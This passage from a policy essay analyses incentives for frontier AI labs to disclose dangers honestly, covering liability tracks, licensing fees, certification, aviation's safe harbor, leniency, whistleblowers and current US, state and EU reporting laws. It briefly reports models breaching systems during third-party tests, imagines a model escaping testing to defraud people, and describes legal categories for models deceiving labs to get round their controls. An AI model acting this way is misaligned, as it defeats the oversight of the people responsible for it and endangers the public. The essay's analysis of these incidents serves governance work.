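If the auditor finds fewer than 63% of dangers, the risky lab joins the open track and gets the lighter rules meant for safe labs. That may be worse than offering only one track. If the auditor wrongly reports a danger in more than about 3% of safe models, safe labs will prefer the closed track.

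The scheme also fails if damages exceed what a lab can pay. If a safe lab has only $5 billion to lose, it expects to pay $5 million on the closed track, which is less than the cost of openness. Neither lab then opens its records, and most of the victims' losses go uncompensated. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a company in this position has no financial reason to care how much worse an accident gets, and proposes punitive damages. These would help only if courts imposed them for smaller accidents, where the lab could still pay.

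A lab may not know whether its model is risky. With good audits and full damages, a lab that sees a 20% chance of this expects to lose $64 million on the open track and $56 million on the closed one, so it chooses the closed track even if its model is safe. Labs make this choice whenever they put the chance above about 11%. The choice therefore reflects what the lab believes, and an overconfident lab with a risky model looks the same as a lab with a safe one until the auditor finds the problem. Guerreiro and colleagues raise the same difficulty for taxes on AI harm when developers and the rest of society disagree about the risk.

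But Fryer's tracks give that uncertain lab a reason to test its model. If it finds out the truth before choosing a track, it pays $10 million four times out of five and $200 million otherwise, an average of $48 million, so it would spend up to $8 million to find out. By contrast, requiring labs to report voluntary tests can discourage them from running those tests.

A bigger worry is that officials will want to inspect a risky lab that chooses the closed track. By choosing it, the lab practically tells them that its model is dangerous, but not how, and it may still release the model. If risky labs expect an inspection, they won't choose the closed track. If officials keep their promise not to inspect, the public can only sue after an accident. That may be acceptable for biased hiring software, but not for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

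### In defence of uniform rules

Amador and Bagwell's result gives uniform rules a better defence than Fryer allows. If a regulator has nothing to offer in return for information, a single rule may be the best it can do. A single rule also requires no estimate of each lab's expected damages, and it applies to labs that would rather disclose nothing.

Uniform rules work best for facts that a lab can't easily hide. New York's RAISE Act, for instance, makes frontier developers report safety incidents within 72 hours. Incidents often have witnesses, who can reveal that a lab failed to report one. A general description of how a lab manages risk is much harder to check, so Fryer's complaint about paperwork applies more strongly to it. But publishing the description lets employees and courts compare it with what the lab did.

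A legislature that can't agree on strict liability may still agree to make every lab publish the same kind of document. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts that California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, and then set up the working group that laid the groundwork for a transparency law.

### Collecting the money in advance

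A regulator worried that labs can't pay damages later can charge them at the start. In the licensing scheme of Singh and colleagues, a provider pays an entry fee C and picks a licence π, which determines how much it may earn given its test results Z. No licence allows more than R. If P is the probability distribution of the results that a provider's service produces, the scheme must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\pi(Z)] \le C \quad \text{for every licence, if the provider is non-compliant}$$

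$$\mathbb{E}_P[\pi(Z)] > C \quad \text{for at least one licence, if the provider is compliant}$$

Only a compliant provider then expects a profit. The right to sell takes the place of a cash payment, and customers supply the money.

Suppose the fee is $15 million and a licence lets a provider earn at most $250 million. The regulator could let a provider earn the full amount if it passes a test and nothing if it fails. Non-compliant providers will stay out if their chance of passing is at most 6%, because 6% of $250 million is $15 million. A compliant provider with an 80% chance of passing expects to earn $200 million before the fee. The regulator can therefore use an imperfect test if the fee is high enough for the test's error rate.

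Because mixtures of failing models must also fail, the set of non-compliant distributions is convex. If the set is also closed, meaning it includes its boundary, it is a credal set, and Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable scheme then always exists.

If two failing models each expect to earn at most $15 million under every licence, a service that sends half its queries to each also expects to earn at most $15 million, because its results are the average of theirs. If the law counts that service as compliant, the regulator can't offer it a profitable licence without making that licence profitable for at least one of the failing models. If every mixture of failing models also fails, the regulator can draw a straight boundary between the failing set and any compliant provider, and use it to write a licence that is profitable only on the compliant side.

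A regulator can use the result to check whether a rule can work before designing any licences. A minimum average score passes this check, so a regulator could replace a checklist with a weighted average. But then a model that sometimes helps with weapons could still pass because it reliably refuses to help with fraud, which no regulator should accept.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues compared two image classifiers that told land birds from waterbirds. The fee was 15 and the limit on the licence was 250. The non-compliant classifier often relied on the background of the picture instead of the bird. As test cases accumulated, the compliant classifier's licence reached the limit, while the other classifier never earned back its fee. The two differed mostly on hard cases, such as a waterbird on land, so the test had to include some.

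An AI regulator would need test cases that reveal the danger, and it may not know what they are. The scheme also depends on providers knowing their own chances of passing and wanting to sell. It gives a lab no reason to disclose a model it uses only in-house.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed paying labs with protection from lawsuits. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards. Labs could choose to join one, and it would audit them every year. In return, victims could not sue a certified lab under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, when its customers misused its models. The idea of competing private regulators comes largely from Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, which circulated in an earlier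 version. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

A lab would lose the protection for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or if its certifier withdrew the certificate. Even with the protection, it would be liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during testing and defrauded people. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as capping the protection at $500 million of property damage or presuming that a certified lab took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

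Ball argues that society doesn't hold telephone companies liable for fraud committed by phone, and that AI will become as basic to other activities as the telephone is. He also expects juries without technical expertise to set erratic standards. The telephone comparison is weaker for a model that can itself plan a cyberattack, because the developer can train the model to refuse, while a telephone company has no similar way to prevent fraud.

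Certification may attract the wrong labs, because those that expect the most lawsuits gain most from protection. The standards therefore have to be strict enough to keep out labs that won't improve. Ball would have the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence and strip all its clients of protection, so that careful labs would avoid lenient certifiers. But if one certifier covered most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to expose all those labs to lawsuits because of one lab's accident.

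The protection would make labs more honest only if they could keep it after reporting bad news. A lab that expects its certifier to withdraw the certificate after any report of danger will hide the danger. A certifier should let the lab keep the certificate if it reports promptly and holds the model back. Ball's exception for deceit would help, since a lab caught lying would lose its protection from lawsuits.

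### When victims pay the rent

A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, went further than Ball's proposal. Certification would have been a defence against any claim for injury or property damage caused by the product, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected that immunity makes companies less careful and would "force injured parties to absorb losses for which they are not responsible". The state's Chamber of Commerce and its association of consumer attorneys opposed the bill. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that only a handful of organisations would qualify. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal, though he wrote that the views were his own.

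The objection is strong, but victims could still gain as a group. Suppose customers use a lab's models to do $100 million of harm a year, and the lab pays $30 million in damages. Ball reports estimates that about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, so they get $15 million. Under certification they get nothing, but as a group they are better off if the new standards prevent more than $15 million of harm. The people who are still injured would get no damages either way, though a levy on certified labs could compensate them. The American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries is a precedent. It works outside the tort system and, Ball notes, delivers an estimated 85% of its money to victims.

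California dropped the legal protection from SB 813 before the bill became law in September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the text, the state must set up a system for recognising independent auditors by 2028, but no lab has to hire one. A court must treat an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. Labs may pay auditors at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. An audit therefore gives a lab some help in court and perhaps a better reputation, but probably not enough to get it to reveal a serious danger.

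The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that same month that badly designed assessments could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Some lawmakers want to expose labs to more lawsuits. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The act would also give the government more to bargain with, because protection from lawsuits is worth little to a lab that expects to win them.

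### Aviation's safe harbor

American aviation has had a safe harbor for half a century. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but United shared the warning only within the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting program in 1975, and NASA took over the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports.

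According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a licence for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it to NASA within 10 days, though it may still find that the person broke a rule. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, cases that show a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* explains that people keep the protection even if the FAA already knows about the event. Kaplow and Shavell's formula would give little or no discount for such a late report. But the program covers only honest mistakes, which fines do little to prevent, so the FAA loses little deterrence by waiving them, and it learns how the mistake happened.

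NASA separates the reporter from the regulator, describing itself as an independent "honest-broker" (NASA, 2021). Its analysts may phone the reporter for details, but they then remove all identifying information, return the part of the form with the reporter's name and destroy the original.

The program received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, it had received more than two million reports, and NASA had sent out 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, but airports and the FAA often act on its alerts. After one alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, for example, a representative said the airport would enlarge and move them.

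The reports can't show how common a danger is. The yearly number rose from 65,656 in 2020 to 106,087 in 2023, but people flew less during the pandemic and reporting is voluntary, so the rise doesn't mean flying became more dangerous. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, cautions against treating the database as a valid statistical sample. The number of reports also depends on how easy and safe it is to file one. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) found that a separate program for air traffic controllers brought in far more reports than before, and officials said the reports were also more candid.

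A similar system could help AI labs learn from each other's accidents. When Irregular found that four labs' models had breached systems during its tests, the labs disclosed this separately over seven weeks. A body like NASA could have sent one anonymous warning to those labs and others. Hiding a lab's identity would be harder than hiding a pilot's, though, because there are few frontier labs and a description of a model's abilities may identify the lab.

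The protection would also help a lab less than it helps a pilot. A pilot who reports a wrong turn on a runway loses almost nothing once the FAA waives the penalty, but a lab that reports a dangerous model may still lose months of sales. Knowingly releasing a dangerous model also wouldn't count as an honest mistake. Aviation's safe harbor therefore suits near misses and accidental breaches, but not a known danger in a model that a lab is about to sell. The safe harbor also protects the person who files the report, not the airline, so the closest equivalent at a lab would protect the engineer who saw what went wrong.

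## Rival labs and employees as other sources of information

A lab can demand an information rent only for something the regulator cannot learn elsewhere. Rival labs build similar models by similar methods, and a lab's own staff see its test results before anyone else. A regulator that can get information from either group may be able to pay the lab less for honest disclosure.

### Paying each lab what its rival spent

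*A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed basing the price a regulated firm receives on the costs of identical firms. The safeguard in the earlier example costs $20 million with good technology and $24 million with bad. Managers can cut either cost by $10 million through effort worth $5 million. Suppose two labs need the safeguard and have the same technology, but the regulator doesn't know whether it is good or bad. The regulator pays each lab what the other spent, plus $5 million for effort.

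A lab's own spending no longer affects what it receives, so it keeps every dollar it saves and cuts its costs by the full $10 million. Both labs end up spending the same amount, either $10 million or $14 million, and neither makes a profit. If the regulator had only one lab to observe, it would have had to leave that lab a rent if the lab was efficient.

Medicare, the American health scheme for older people, has paid hospitals in roughly this way since 1983, with a flat rate per admission based on the national average cost for each diagnosis. *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 2002) reports that the average stay of Medicare patients fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985. Critics feared that hospitals would send patients home too early, though a 1991 survey of the research found little direct evidence of worse care. An AI regulator should worry more about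 quality, because poor safety work is harder to detect than a patient's return to hospital.

The scheme also needs labs that are alike. If one lab has the good technology and the other the bad, the first makes $4 million and the second loses $4 million and may drop out. Shleifer's method can correct only for differences that the regulator observes.

### Checking one danger report against another

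Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, studied bidders who know something about each other that the seller does not. They worked out when the seller can use this to earn as much as if it knew what every bidder was willing to pay. The same principle works when a regulator asks labs to report dangers.

Suppose two labs are about to release models, and each model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The labs use similar methods, so the chance that one model is dangerous is 60% if the other is dangerous and 10% if the other is safe. As before, a lab gains V = $100 million by passing a dangerous model off as safe.

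The regulator asks both labs at once. A lab that reports "safe" gets a bonus of $20 million if its rival also reports "safe", and pays a charge of $180 million if its rival reports danger. If the rival is honest, a lab with a safe model collects the bonus 90% of the time and pays the charge 10% of the time, so it breaks even on average. A lab that lies about a dangerous model collects the bonus 40% of the time and pays the charge 60% of the time, so it loses $100 million on average. That loss cancels its gain from lying, and the regulator pays no rent.

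Let a be the chance that the rival's model is dangerous when the lab's own is, and b the chance when the lab's own is safe. The charge has to be

$$x = V\,\frac{1-b}{a-b}$$

The weaker the link between the two labs' risks, the closer a is to b and the larger the charge. The last column below shows the rent that remains if the regulator can't make a lab pay more than $100 million.

| Chance rival is dangerous if own model is dangerous | Chance if own model is safe | Charge needed ($ millions) | Bonus ($ millions) | Rent left with a $100 million penalty cap ($ millions) |
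|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 180 | 20 | 44 |
| 30% | 17.5% | 660 | 140 | 85 |
| 25% | 18.75% | 1,300 | 300 | 92 |
| 20% | 20% | none is enough | – | 100 |

In theory, then, even a slight correlation eliminates the rent, which is a reason to be suspicious of the result. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante 2003) cites an earlier proof by Robert that the result fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. With a cap of $1 million, like the maximum fine under California's law, the rent in the first row would still be more than $99 million.

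The charge is also hard to defend in court. An honest lab with a safe model pays $180 million one time in ten because a competitor's model turned out to be dangerous.

The leading models' abilities seem to be strongly correlated. Models from four labs breached systems during Irregular's tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in cryptography. The labs' safeguards may differ much more, so a regulator should learn more from comparing labs' reports of what their models can do than from comparing reports of how well they control them.

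### When the labs agree to say nothing

The two-lab scheme has a second equilibrium, in which both labs report "safe" whatever they find. If a lab with a dangerous model expects the other to do this, it gains $100 million from the release and a $20 million bonus by also reporting "safe". The regulator then pays $40 million for two worthless reports. This can happen without any agreement between the labs.

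The regulator can keep labs from hiding danger together by rewarding a lab that reports danger when its rival reports "safe". A reward of $125 million would exceed the $120 million the lab would make by also reporting "safe". If its rival is honest, a lab with a safe model wouldn't gain from a false alarm, because it would collect the reward 90% of the time, or $112.5 million on average, and lose $120 million in sales. But even when both labs are honest, a lab with a dangerous model is the only one to report danger 40% of the time, so the regulator pays an average of $50 million per dangerous model, half the original rent.

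Two labs that can pay each other are harder to set against each other, because together they gain $240 million by lying. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) analyzes people who can sign an enforceable agreement about what to tell a government. The government then has to choose between efficiency and rent, as it does when there is no correlation to exploit. If the correlation is nearly perfect, however, the government can threaten to produce nothing whenever the reports disagree. This threat breaks up the agreement, and society loses almost nothing because disagreement is so rare. For AI, this would mean holding back both models whenever two very similar labs gave different answers.

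Courts won't enforce a promise between labs to deceive the government, so Laffont and Martimort's model gives an upper limit on what collusion could achieve. But tacit agreement is a serious possibility, because there are only a few frontier labs and they deal with each other year after year.

### Why more competitors can mean less information

All these schemes need a regulator that can transfer money and keep its promises. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) assumes a regulator that can do neither, and finds that competition can leave it less informed.

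In their model, a regulator must decide whether to allow a new technology. An incumbent firm dominates the current market, and the entrants earn nothing. If the regulator approves the technology, each firm's product has a random quality, the best product takes the whole market, and its maker's profit equals its quality. The public also benefits from quality, but suffers extra harm if the winning product's quality falls below a threshold. The firms know how good every product would be, while the regulator knows only the probabilities. Each firm can recommend approval or a ban, but recommendations are free to make and carry no proof.

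An entrant earns nothing under a ban, so it recommends approval whenever it would win the market, even with a harmful product. The regulator can learn from this recommendation who would win, but not whether the product is harmful. The incumbent has a profitable business to lose, so it recommends approval only if it would win with a product better than its current one. Such a product is also good for the public, so the regulator can believe the recommendation. But the incumbent keeps quiet about any good technology that would let a rival replace it.

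Suppose each firm's new product has an even chance of beating the existing one, and the regulator fears harm so much that it approves a product only if the incumbent recommends it. With n firms, the incumbent recommends approval with probability (1 − 0.5ⁿ)/n.

| Number of firms | Chance that the best new product beats the existing one | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
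| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1% |

Callander and Li prove that as the number of firms grows without limit, so does the expected quality of the best product, but the chance of approval falls to zero. A regulator this cautious would do better to grant the incumbent a monopoly.

A regulator that is less worried about harm will approve by default once there are enough firms. It then rejects a technology only if nobody recommends approval, which happens when the incumbent would win the new market with a product worse than its current one. With n firms, the incumbent wins in only one case out of n, so with five firms the regulator gets a warning about only one harmful technology in five.

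Callander and Li give the example of FM radio. In the 1930s the incumbent, RCA, told American regulators that FM would interfere with AM stations and with early television. Nobody could test these claims at the time, and the resulting restrictions delayed FM by well over a decade.

### How well this fits AI labs

Callander and Li present AI as a leading case. The companies hold the knowledge of the risks, mistakes may be irreversible, and few governments can pay for information or commit to ignoring it. Most governments also let labs release models unless someone raises an alarm, so the second version, in which competition suppresses warnings, probably fits AI better than the one in which good products never appear.

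The sharp line between incumbent and entrants fits AI less well, because every leading lab already sells models and would lose something if a disaster led to a ban. Callander and Li expect more firms to be credible when several profit from the status quo, but each would still speak only for its own position. They also assume that firms know exactly how good or harmful their products will be, and AI labs don't know this.

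The result also depends on which equilibrium the firms play. With three or more firms, another equilibrium exists in which they all tell the truth and the regulator ignores any lone dissenter. Callander and Li set it aside because firms with nothing to gain would have no reason to lobby. A regulator could weaken that objection by requiring every lab to answer, but it couldn't make the labs coordinate on the truth.

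Their remedies suit AI badly. One is to promise the incumbent a temporary monopoly so that it will recommend a technology that eventually replaces it. If the incumbent values profits 10% less for each year it has to wait, a five-year monopoly is enough only if the new product earns at least 2.4 times as much as the old one. Another is to let the incumbent buy the entrant with the best product. Either remedy would give one company control of a powerful technology and leave the regulator without rivals' reports to compare.

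Verifiable evidence is a better remedy, and Callander and Li say their model does not apply where firms can supply it. If the regulator can rerun a lab's tests, or an embedded evaluator can confirm them, a newcomer can prove its model is safe. A rival that hopes for a ban also has a reason to look for dangers and prove them. Regulators should take a lab's reproducible tests of a competitor's model seriously but give little weight to its opinion of that model, especially since labs may exaggerate danger when it suits them.

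Labs have begun to test each other's models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a pilot exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI and recommends that labs also share information about incidents and near misses. Felstead warns that fear of antitrust law may discourage such collaboration and proposes legal safe harbors. These should cover sharing test results but not coordinating reports to the regulator, because labs that talk about safety could also agree on what to conceal.

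### Making labs compete on measured safety

A regulator that can measure safety itself may not need to ask labs about it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a contest in which every lab submits its model for testing. Models below a minimum safety score can't go on sale. The regulator pairs the rest at random, and the safer model in each pair wins an extra reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get back what they spent on safety.

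Suppose the reward is worth $30 million and a lab that just meets the minimum has a 50% chance of winning it. If spending another $5 million on safety would raise that chance to 80%, the lab does the work because its expected reward rises by $9 million. It would have no reason to do that work under a plain minimum standard. Bornstein and colleagues found in experiments that the auction raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler rules.

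The scheme assumes that more spending always increases safety, that one score can measure safety, and that labs and the regulator test on the same kind of data. These assumptions are reasonable for filtering bias out of a chatbot, but a dangerous ability that the test misses would not affect the score. With four or five labs, they might also tacitly agree to stop at the minimum and let chance decide who gets the rewards.

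Later work has looked more at how rules affect different kinds of developer. Bornstein and colleagues cite a 2025 model by Laufer and others in which one company builds a general-purpose AI and another adapts it. In that model, regulating only one company can backfire, while regulating both can improve safety. Singh and colleagues (2026) return to the problem of private information, but their licences screen each provider separately instead of making providers compete.

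### The race to confess

Competition authorities have a lot of experience with companies that share a secret. A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high, and many countries now promise leniency to the first member that confesses.

Suppose two labs have agreed to hide a danger that both their models share. Silence is worth $30 million to each, and there is a 20% chance that the regulator will find out and fine each of them $100 million, so each expects to gain $10 million. Without leniency, neither would confess, because confession would bring a certain fine. Now suppose the first to confess pays nothing and the other pays in full. Let q be the chance that the rival is about to confess, and suppose that if both rush to the regulator, each has an even chance of arriving first. Confessing is better than silence if

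$$-50q > 10(1-q) - 100q$$

which holds once q is above one in six. A small amount of distrust is therefore enough to start a race. The immunity must go only to the first, because if the second lab also paid nothing, each could safely wait for the other. In 2008 companies were queuing outside Spain's competition authority a week before its leniency program opened.

The effect of leniency is hard to measure because researchers see only the cartels that authorities catch. To address this, Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, modeled how cartels form and collapse, then tested the model on every American cartel case over 20 years. The results were consistent with leniency both deterring cartels and helping to detect them. Brenner found no evidence in European cases from 1990 to 2003 that the EU's 1996 program made collusion harder, but most of those years came before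 the EU revised the program in 2002.

Leniency also seems to work mainly on firms that already feel threatened. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimate that 80% to 90% of leniency applications to the US Department of Justice came after it had opened an investigation. An AI regulator that never investigates shouldn't expect labs to compete to report first.

### Leniency inside the lab

A lab that hides a danger by itself has no partner that could report it, but its employees could. Angelucci and Han (2015), in *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, study a worker who gains from breaking a rule, perhaps by skipping a tedious safety check, and an employer who can prevent or tolerate this.

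They find that a worker who confesses should get a lower penalty than they could expect on average by staying silent, and no penalty if they are indifferent to risk. The employer should have only part of its penalty waived. This deters more misconduct without extra audits, because a worker who can confess without penalty will do so unless the employer pays for silence, which makes tolerating misconduct more expensive.

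Suppose an engineer skipped a test, and the lab now faces a 25% chance of a $40 million fine. The engineer faces a 25% chance of prison and would want $5 million to bear that risk. If the engineer gets full amnesty for confessing, silence costs the lab $15 million: $5 million to the engineer and an expected fine of $10 million. The regulator can therefore charge the lab up to $15 million after a confession, instead of $10 million, before silence becomes cheaper for the lab.

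If the employer reports the worker first, Angelucci and Han would lower the employer's penalty and punish the worker in full, so each has a reason to report before the other. Angelucci and Han point out that real leniency programs for companies often protect the workers too, which removes a worker's reason to come forward alone.

The amnesty model fits cases where an engineer cuts corners better than cases where a chief executive decides to release a dangerous AI system. In the second case, the employees who know about the danger may have done nothing wrong, so they need job protection rather than amnesty, and some may need to be paid to come forward.

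### What a whistleblower is worth

Employees who might report a danger raise p, the chance that a lab's lie is discovered. Suppose audits catch 30% of lies and ten employees know about a danger, each with an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 40%, which raises p from 30% to 58%. With a $1 million fine, the payment needed for an honest report falls from $69.7 million to about $41 million. If 50 employees know, it falls to about $4 million.

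A lab could respond by telling fewer people about its test results, which would make its safety work worse. The regulator could discourage this by requiring the lab to share serious findings with a safety team of some minimum size.

Money appears to make employees more willing to report wrongdoing. The US False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government receive up to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and such rewards are common, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

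Offering employees a share of the fine may not persuade them to report if the fine is small. An employee who risks losing $2 million in company shares, and thinks there is an even chance that the regulator will act on the report, needs a reward of at least $4 million. A 30% share of a $1 million fine is only $300,000, so the regulator would have to raise the fine to about $13 million or pay the reward from another source.

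### Protections for AI lab employees in late 2026

No US federal law specifically protects AI employees who report risks. AIWI (2026), an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, describes the existing protection as a patchwork of state laws and statutes written for other industries. California's SB 53 bars frontier labs from retaliating against staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest labs to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

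Ordinary whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal acts, and hiding or releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to people's health or safety. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* calls this protection the bill's most important feature. Employees would only have to reasonably believe that the danger was real to qualify.

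Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill might not protect outside evaluators hired to test models, or employees who report violations of state AI laws. Leaving out evaluators would be a serious mistake, because they are among the few outsiders who could contradict a lab's report.

Labs can also discourage reports through contracts. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which may deter both current and former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, was prepared to lose his shares rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company, but few regulators can count on other employees to do the same.

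Congress had not passed Grassley's bill by late summer 2026. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither Grassley's bill nor the California law offers a reward for reporting a danger. An AI lab employee might receive one only under a general scheme, such as the US securities regulator's, and only if the lab has also broken the law that the scheme enforces.

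## What current AI laws offer and threaten

Today's main reporting laws for frontier labs fine labs that fail to report, but none pays a lab for telling the truth. California passed the first such law in the United States in 2025, and New York and Illinois have followed, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union has its own law, with much larger fines.

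### California's SB 53

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a lab must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or gets hurt as a result.
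- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
- The lab loses control of a model, and a person dies or gets hurt.
- A model deceives the lab to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

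Only the last can happen before anyone suffers harm. The lab in the running example, whose model can break into well-defended networks, has had no incident, so it does not have to file an incident report. But it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases the model. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

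The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the lab made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation for a false statement, a missing report or a failure to follow the lab's own published safety framework. Legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million and narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

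Under SB 53, the maximum fine is the same for a late report as for no report. Fines depend on severity, so a court might impose a smaller fine on a lab that reports on day 20, but this isn't guaranteed. A lab that has missed the deadline therefore has little legal reason to report. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the fines apply only to labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

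Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. SB 53 does not stop the attorney general from using a report as evidence against the lab that filed it. The only benefit a lab gets from reporting promptly is avoiding the fine for not reporting.

### New York's RAISE Act

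New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its text copies California's list of four kinds of incident almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

The deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. It runs from when the lab determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it has learned enough to reasonably believe so, if that is earlier, so a lab can't delay its report by putting off the meeting where it would decide. California's deadline runs from when the lab "discovers" an incident, which leaves more room for argument.

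Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the original figures were $10 million and $30 million. The reports are exempt from public disclosure, but the office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who brings the cases for fines. New York doesn't reduce fines for prompt reporting either.

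New York's office, whose running costs the labs pay, may also write rules that require further reports. It could therefore ask labs about near misses without a new statute. California's narrower annual review covers the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not that of an incident.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

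The Code of Practice, which labs may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A lab has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Labs that sign must also give the AI Office a report on each new model's risks and safeguards around the time of the model's release. The lab in the running example would have to include its findings in that report.

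Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on general-purpose AI models or for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The Commission takes commitments under the Code of Practice into account when it sets a fine, which rewards labs for signing, but the Act contains no fixed discount for reporting early.

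### A federal demand without a federal law

No single federal law is aimed at labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and labs have no general duty to report dangerous behavior they discover (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, September 2026). Older laws cover some cases. Every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, for example, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its products are.

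The following month, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It then put a senior defense official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

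These practices use the term "control incident" for cases where an agent does something serious that nobody told it to do and thereby weakens the lab's controls over it, even if nobody outside the lab is affected. They also include channels for reporting near misses, tamper-resistant logs, and investigations of root causes. They would cover much more than California's law, but labs are not required to follow them. As of December 2026, the federal government demands immediate disclosure, but no general statute backs that demand.

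| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) | US federal measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | October 2026 |
| What labs report | Four kinds of incident, plus summaries of risk assessments | Same as California | Serious incidents, plus model risk reports under the Code | Control incidents and near misses |
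| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | NIST, NSA and CISA; White House process in preparation |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | "Immediately", but with no legal deadline |
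| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None specific to AI |
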